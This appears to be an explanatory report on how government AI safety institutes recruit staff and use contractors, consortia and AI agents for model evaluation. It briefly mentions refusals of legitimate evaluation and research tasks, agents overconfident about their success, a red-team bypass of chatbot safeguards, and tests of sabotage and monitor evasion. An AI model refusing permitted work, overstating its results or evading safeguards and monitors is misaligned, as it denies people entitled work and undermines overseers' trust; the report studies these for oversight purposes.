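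In 2026, researchers from the UK institute's Alignment Team and the research group Timaeus founded Resolution, a non-profit that works on ways to be more confident that very advanced AI will do what people intend. One founder, Alex Holness-Tofts, had led strategy and operations for the institute's £30 million Alignment Project, according to a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

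Resolution has a $160 million (about £119 million) grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, equal to nearly two years of the UK institute's budget. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* promised pay well above what non-profits and universities normally offer, though without shares to match those at the leading companies. Resolution was hiring scientists, engineers and operations staff, whom the UK institute also needs.

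Resolution could be harder for the institute to compete with for researchers than an AI company. In 2023 Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce couldn't compete on pay but could compete on mission. The institute doesn't have that advantage over Resolution, a well-funded non-profit with much the same mission and no civil service rules to follow. However, Resolution can't offer early access to unreleased models on the same terms, or the chance to advise ministers from inside the government. Those attractions matter a lot to people who want to test models, but perhaps much less to someone who wants to prove theorems about alignment.

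Raff warned in 2018 that promoting or moving a technical leader could create an "AI vacuum", because the people that leader had trained might follow or take better-paid jobs in industry. He recommended that leaders train their successors before they move. He also recommended better computers and easier approval for conferences, which cost little compared with salaries. The UK institute already offers ample computing power, money for conferences and opportunities to publish.

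Even with ordinary turnover, an institute has to hire steadily to stay the same size. If technical staff stay for three years on average, a team of 100 loses 33 people a year and has to replace almost three a month. The UK institute's technical staff grew by perhaps one or two people a month between August 2025 and June 2026. It could have recruited few people, or it could have hired four or five a month and lost most of the gain to departures. Nobody outside the institute can tell which happened without turnover figures. Faster selection would help with weak recruitment but wouldn't reduce departures.

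### Why some researchers accept

The Star reported that many of the UK institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Some described the job as a government "tour of duty". They joined for the mission, access to models, and influence, and the job's limited length makes it easier to give up higher pay.

Irving had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he took his first government job. *Why I joined AISI*, his essay on the institute's website, begins with the argument that coordination is important and under-resourced. A researcher at one company can make that company's models safer, but has little power over its competitors. A government institute can work with all the companies, which makes it more attractive to someone who thinks the danger comes from the industry as a whole.

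Access to models affects recruitment because companies normally offer more of it. In 2023 Hogarth listed the prestige and learning opportunities of the leading companies among his difficulties, separately from pay. A researcher who leaves a company may worry about falling behind. The UK institute can offer its staff access to several companies' models before release, while an employee of one company normally sees only that company's. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. But the institute's researchers don't learn how companies train their models, so someone who wants to build models will learn more at a company.

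Staff can also see the results of their work fairly quickly. Davies's team bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips from it. The team reports such weaknesses to the companies, which try to fix them. Davies had studied computer science at Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

A fixed period in government limits how much pay a researcher gives up. Someone who leaves a $1 million package for the UK institute's top salary would lose about $800,000 a year before tax, or $1.6 million over two years and $16 million over a 20-year career. The notice for the cybersecurity researcher asked for at least 24 months and four days a week. Two years is long enough to learn the work and complete several evaluations.

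People who accepted the job gave all of these reasons, some of them in material meant to recruit others. Irving's essay, for example, was partly an appeal to technical people to follow him. Few people would write on their employer's website that they had joined because a company rejected them or because they wanted a better job later. Two years of testing every major company's models could greatly help a 25-year-old's career, so taking the job doesn't show whether mission or ambition mattered more to them.

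People's sacrifices are better evidence of their motives than what they write. Hogarth sold shares that might have made him a fortune, and Irving left a senior post at DeepMind. The founders of Resolution left the government for an organisation that can't match the shares the leading companies offer. If money had been their main concern, they would more likely have gone to one of those companies. So the mission seems to motivate part of the UK institute's staff, even after they leave.

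Other AI specialists may not feel the same way. A survey of specialists in general, including people who had refused a government job or never considered one, would be a good test. It should ask them to choose between realistic offers, since almost everyone will agree that public service is important when they don't have to give anything up for it. Employers' and researchers' observations of the wider market suggest that money and convenience matter a lot. Pal saw in-demand Europeans leave for higher pay in the United States, and the Commission lost candidates to employers that decided sooner.

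The people who join can also afford to earn less, which is easier with savings or without children, and many were probably worried about AI before they applied. The way the UK institute finds people may strengthen this selection. Effective altruists have been concerned about dangerous AI for many years, and their website lists the institute's vacancies. Before joining the institute, Holness-Tofts built a headhunting tool for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that has led to more than 50 placements in AI safety and governance. These networks are a sensible place to find people who will accept lower pay, but they reach only a small part of the profession.

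An institute that recruits mainly through such networks may find it much harder to hire its second hundred researchers than its first, because the most willing people have already joined. Higher pay and faster selection would then matter more than at the start. Its staff may also share the same ideas about which risks deserve attention. Virologists and security specialists from elsewhere in government bring different experience, but the institute would also benefit from machine-learning researchers who have never thought much about catastrophic risk and would be interested mainly in the technical problems.

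## How far outside experts and automation can replace in-house staff

An institute that can't hire enough researchers can pay other organisations or use AI systems to do part of the work. Outside groups are already building tests for the European Commission, and the UK institute uses AI models to help read the records of its evaluations. But someone inside government still has to be able to tell when a result is wrong, and that takes much the same skills as producing it.

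### Grants, partners and a consortium

The UK's AI Security Institute funds a lot of outside research. According to the institute, its Alignment Project announced its first 60 projects in February 2026 and had £27 million in total funding. The institute has also made 20 grants for research on protecting society from AI risks, and in 2024 it offered a bounty for new tests and scaffolding. Some companies work with it more closely. Meridian Labs helped build Inspect Scout, the institute's software for searching transcripts, and the security company Irregular helped study how much computing power a cyber test needs.

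Grants need the least supervision, because a project that fails costs the institute only money. The institute still needs people who know the field well enough to choose between applications. A bounty saves less work than it seems to, because an engineer at the institute has to check that each outsider's test runs, that the scoring is right and that a model can't cheat.

The American institute drew on outside experts through a consortium. By October 2024 it had over 200 members, including universities, civil society groups and companies such as Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon, CSIS reported. The institute itself had about a dozen staff. Members were to contribute to nine kinds of guidance, on subjects such as testing environments and the skills that AI workers need. Their role did not include testing a particular company's unreleased model, which would have been impractical with that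 company's competitors among the members. A consortium can supply drafts and ideas, but a small staff then has to reconcile the members' competing wishes.

### The EU's panel and contractors

The EU has the most formal arrangements for using outside experts. On 1 June 2026 it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve two-year terms and can send the office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. At least 80% must come from the EU and a few associated European countries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so up to 12 can come from elsewhere. This gives the Commission access to American or British scientists it isn't allowed to employ.

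The panel has more members than the AI safety unit has staff, but they are advisers, and most presumably have other jobs. The Commission also took more than eight months to announce the members after applications closed in September 2025.

Contractors do more of the daily work. The AI Office planned to spend €9.08 million on six lots of outside technical help, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks.

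The non-profit FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN lot. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, and three other organisations are subcontractors. Over three years they will model the risks, build tests, try to get models to give dangerous help, and brief the Commission on new developments, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026).

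If all six lots run for three years, the €9.08 million comes to about €3 million a year. At the €100,000 that the Commission budgets for each extra contract agent, that would pay for about 30 people, nearly as many as the safety unit has now. Contractors probably provide fewer people for the same money, because they have overheads and may charge more. But the Commission gets specialists who would never have applied for a one-year contract in Brussels, and it doesn't have to recruit them one at a time.

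### Dividing the work among institutes

Institutes could also rely on each other. In 2024 CSIS thought it was too early to give members of the international network fixed roles, since most of the institutes were only months old. But it said that sharing every responsibility equally could waste time and staff, and suggested that the more mature institutes, such as the American, British and Singaporean ones, could do more while others contributed in specialised ways.

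So far, the institutes have shared tools and tests more than they have specialised. The UK and US institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. NIST also contributed to a paper with the UK institute on reviewing transcripts and advised on the design of Inspect Scout. Sharing software is probably the least expensive way for institutes to cooperate.

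Real specialisation would save more staff but carry more risk. An institute that left all its cyber testing to the UK would have had no new results from the highest-risk evaluations in August 2026, when the UK institute had paused them. One that relied on American findings would have had a similar problem while the centre in Washington wasn't publishing. CSIS also warned that the law may limit what institutes can tell each other about a company's model. A partner institute could therefore know about a danger but not be allowed to explain it.

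### Does only the top of a regulator need rare expertise?

*Certified Safe* (2024) makes the most optimistic case for a small expert staff. It proposes that American companies should need government approval to train and release the most advanced models, much as aircraft makers need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It accepts that recruitment would be hard, since only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with 9% of all PhD holders. But it gives several reasons why this may matter less than it seems:

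- The regulator could pass much of the work to the companies applying for approval, for example by having the more trusted ones supply automated evaluations. Only senior supervisors, and above all those who decide on approvals, would then need rare technical expertise.
- Few companies can afford to train such models, so there would be few applications at any one time.
- Academics could join particular projects as consultants.
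- The regulator would build up private knowledge of past models and of how each company behaves.

*Certified Safe* itself doubts that an agency without significant technical expertise could reliably check complex AI experiments, though it leaves the question open. It cites the FAA's certification service, which employs more than 1,400 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other experts.

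Two of its reasons look weaker now than in 2024. The UK institute had tested more than 30 systems by the end of 2025, so there are no longer just a few models to examine. Trusting companies to test themselves has gone badly in aviation too. *Certified Safe* mentions in a footnote Boeing's attempt to evade compliance when the FAA certified the 737 MAX.

The bigger difficulty is that a senior official can't judge a result from the score alone. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 attempts by AI agents at 71 cyber tasks. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Anyone who saw only the pass rates would have mistaken these failures for a lack of ability. The institute's staff found the actual causes by examining the transcripts.

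A government that buys its tests needs staff who can repeat part of a contractor's work and notice what is missing. Assigning one machine-learning engineer and one specialist to each of the EU's five risks would take ten people, which a unit of 38 can manage. So *Certified Safe* is right that a regulator can do without most of the people who build tests, but it still needs more experts than the few who sign the approvals.

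Checking matters even more when governments share a contractor. SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the American centre when the EU chose it (SecureBio 2026). Using the same experts is efficient, and there aren't many of them. But if one of their methods has a flaw, the EU and the US could get the same wrong answer and take their agreement as confirmation.

### Confidential models and independence

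Contractors also have to see things that governments and companies want to keep secret. The European Commission's tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act*, named after the law, calls for new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. This makes sense because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. Yet six organisations are working on the CBRN lot alone, and each person who knows the questions could leak them. It would be safer for contractors to build a test and try it out on public models, and for government staff to run the final version on an unreleased model. The government would then need its own engineers to run the test.

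The rules on independence are clearest for the EU's panel. During their term, members may not work for or contract with a provider of general-purpose models, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The AI Office must manage any conflicts of interest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, so the panel also adds to the workload of the staff it is meant to help.

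The EU's code of practice also provides for evaluators from outside the company that developed a model. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, shows that the AI Office was still asking experts how independent and qualified those evaluators should be. AI companies are the obvious customers for professional model testers, so a ban on working for them would shrink the pool of evaluators, as it would the pool of candidates for an institute's own staff.

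The strict rule makes sense for people who advise on whether a model is dangerous, because their judgements are hard to check. It is less necessary for people who write test questions, if government staff can examine the questions and rerun them.

### Machine-learning researchers in consulting firms

Consulting firms might be another source of skilled people. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) tried to count the machine-learning researchers at these firms, looking for people who could train a model from scratch, turn a written method into working code and find out why training had gone wrong. They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine-learning consulting, with about 3.27 million employees in total.

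The team searched LinkedIn profiles with keyword filters and had three AI models classify about 250,000 of them. For firms without full profiles, the team estimated the number of researchers from keyword counts. The central estimate was 1,121 researchers, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. About four-fifths of them were in 81 firms, and the team found nobody suitable in 126 others.

The estimate is even less certain than the wide interval suggests. In a test on 585 profiles that people had already classified, the method correctly rejected 92.6% of those who weren't machine-learning researchers. Wrongly accepting the other 7.4% among 3.27 million employees would add some 240,000 people to a list with about a thousand real researchers. The team dealt with this by assuming that such researchers make up between 10% of staff in the smallest firms and 0.1% in the largest, and the estimate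 depends heavily on those assumptions. When applied to Anthropic, the method found nine researchers among 2,000 employees, which Schons and colleagues call implausibly low.

Their work trial is more convincing. They approached 97 companies, more than half from outside the 403, and invited eight to a three-day task in the summer of 2025. Each had to write code for a method that removes dangerous knowledge from a model. Three scored over 90%, and two more earned a conditional recommendation. Eight companies is a small sample, and they had volunteered, but the trial shows that some consultants can do this work.

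The main advantage of contractors for a government is that salary limits don't apply to them. The companies charged between $45 and $350 an hour, except for two that did the trial free. For a year of 1,800 hours, that is $81,000 to $630,000, so the most expensive would cost about three times the top salary at the UK institute. Governments already pay consultants in other fields such prices without a public argument about an official's pay.

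But the consultants are spread around the world, and many couldn't get a security clearance quickly. The search covered only machine learning, so it provides no evidence about virologists. Small firms often lacked spare staff, and large ones wanted a minimum contract size. Even capable firms preferred the client to provide a "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to decide what the work should achieve. Without such a person, a government could buy a lot of good engineering work on the wrong problem.

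### What AI agents can already do

Schons and colleagues gave the same task to agents using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and all failed, scoring 30 to 40%. Those models date from mid-2025, so the result is badly out of date. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether newer models can choose good experiments. It used eight machine-learning problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested decided what to try. In every case, the same AI agent then wrote the code and ran it on a single specialised chip for up to 40 hours.

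Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best attempt on each problem as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for the experts. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Agents can do much of a research engineer's work and a growing part of a research scientist's.

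Some of the remaining weaknesses matter a good deal for safety testing. The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. *rTaste* (2026) cites studies in which agents were also overconfident about their success on coding tasks.

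The problems in *TasteVal* also came with a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. An institute's work is more like the version without a score, because no program can check whether a biology test measures a real danger. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also refused to do one of the eight problems. An institute that wants help designing tests for weapons or cyberattacks would probably get more refusals, unless the developer agreed to switch off the safeguards.

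Institutes most need help with reading transcripts. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) describes a new tool, mostly from the UK institute, that turns the record of an agent's long run into a searchable timeline. The team tried it on an agent that had spent its run writing a research paper with the help of 79 sub-agents. The run produced almost 13 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), or very roughly ten million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, 40 hours a week, would need about four months to read it all.

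With *Transect*, a reviewer could see that the agent had spent most of its effort on writing and reviewing the manuscript and hardly any on forming hypotheses. AI models label the timeline, and each label links to the passage it describes. According to NIST, the American centre has a similar tool, in which several models score each transcript and include a confidence rating from 1 to 10.

The labels can be wrong. In the *Transect* example, a model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times and gave the same label every time for about 82% of them. Pilditch and colleagues stress that a model can be consistently wrong, and that only comparing its labels with those of human experts would show how often this happens. They also tried to work out why the agents had opened each other's files, but 558 of 922 cases remained unclear. The human reviewer is still responsible for the conclusion.

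### Fewer people per test, or more tests?

Automation should reduce the staff time each test takes, but it may not reduce the number of staff. In a hypothetical example, an evaluation takes ten weeks of work: four to build, one to run and five to read the transcripts. Twenty evaluations a year would take 200 weeks. If AI agents cut the building to two weeks and the reading to one, the total falls to 80. But it is also realistic that new models will arrive twice as often and that each evaluation will need an extra week to check the agents' work. Forty evaluations at five weeks each would again take 200 weeks.

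Pilditch and colleagues report that evaluations are already becoming longer and more frequent, and need more computing power. Institutes also test for more things than they used to. In 2026 the UK institute examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and tried to defeat the monitors that companies use to watch their agents. More capable agents also need better containment, as the UK institute learned in July. For the next few years, automation seems more likely to let a technical team keep up with the growing workload than to let it shrink.

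Checking an AI reviewer can also take months. Suppose a person reads 100 transcripts, chosen at random from those the AI reviewer passed as clean, and finds no cheating. At 95% confidence, up to 3% of all the transcripts it passed could still contain cheating, or 180 out of 6,000. The sample doesn't need to grow with the number of transcripts, which saves work for an institute that runs thousands. But if each transcript is as long as a novel, as many of the UK institute's were in 2025, reading 100 would take one person about four months.

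A large institute can more easily spare staff to check whether software that reads transcripts is accurate. A small team like Korea's, with six people testing models, has the most to gain from such software but the least time to check it. It could use software that a larger institute has already checked, as long as its own tests are similar enough.

Automated review raises the problem of independence again, because the best reviewers are models from the companies that governments are testing. In the *Transect* example, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the work of an agent also running on Claude Opus 4.7. If the model has a blind spot, it may overlook the same thing in its own transcript five times out of five. *Transect* can use judges from several developers, which helps, but their models may have learned some of the same mistakes. An institute would still want people to read some transcripts, especially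 when testing whether a model would deceive or sabotage the people checking it.
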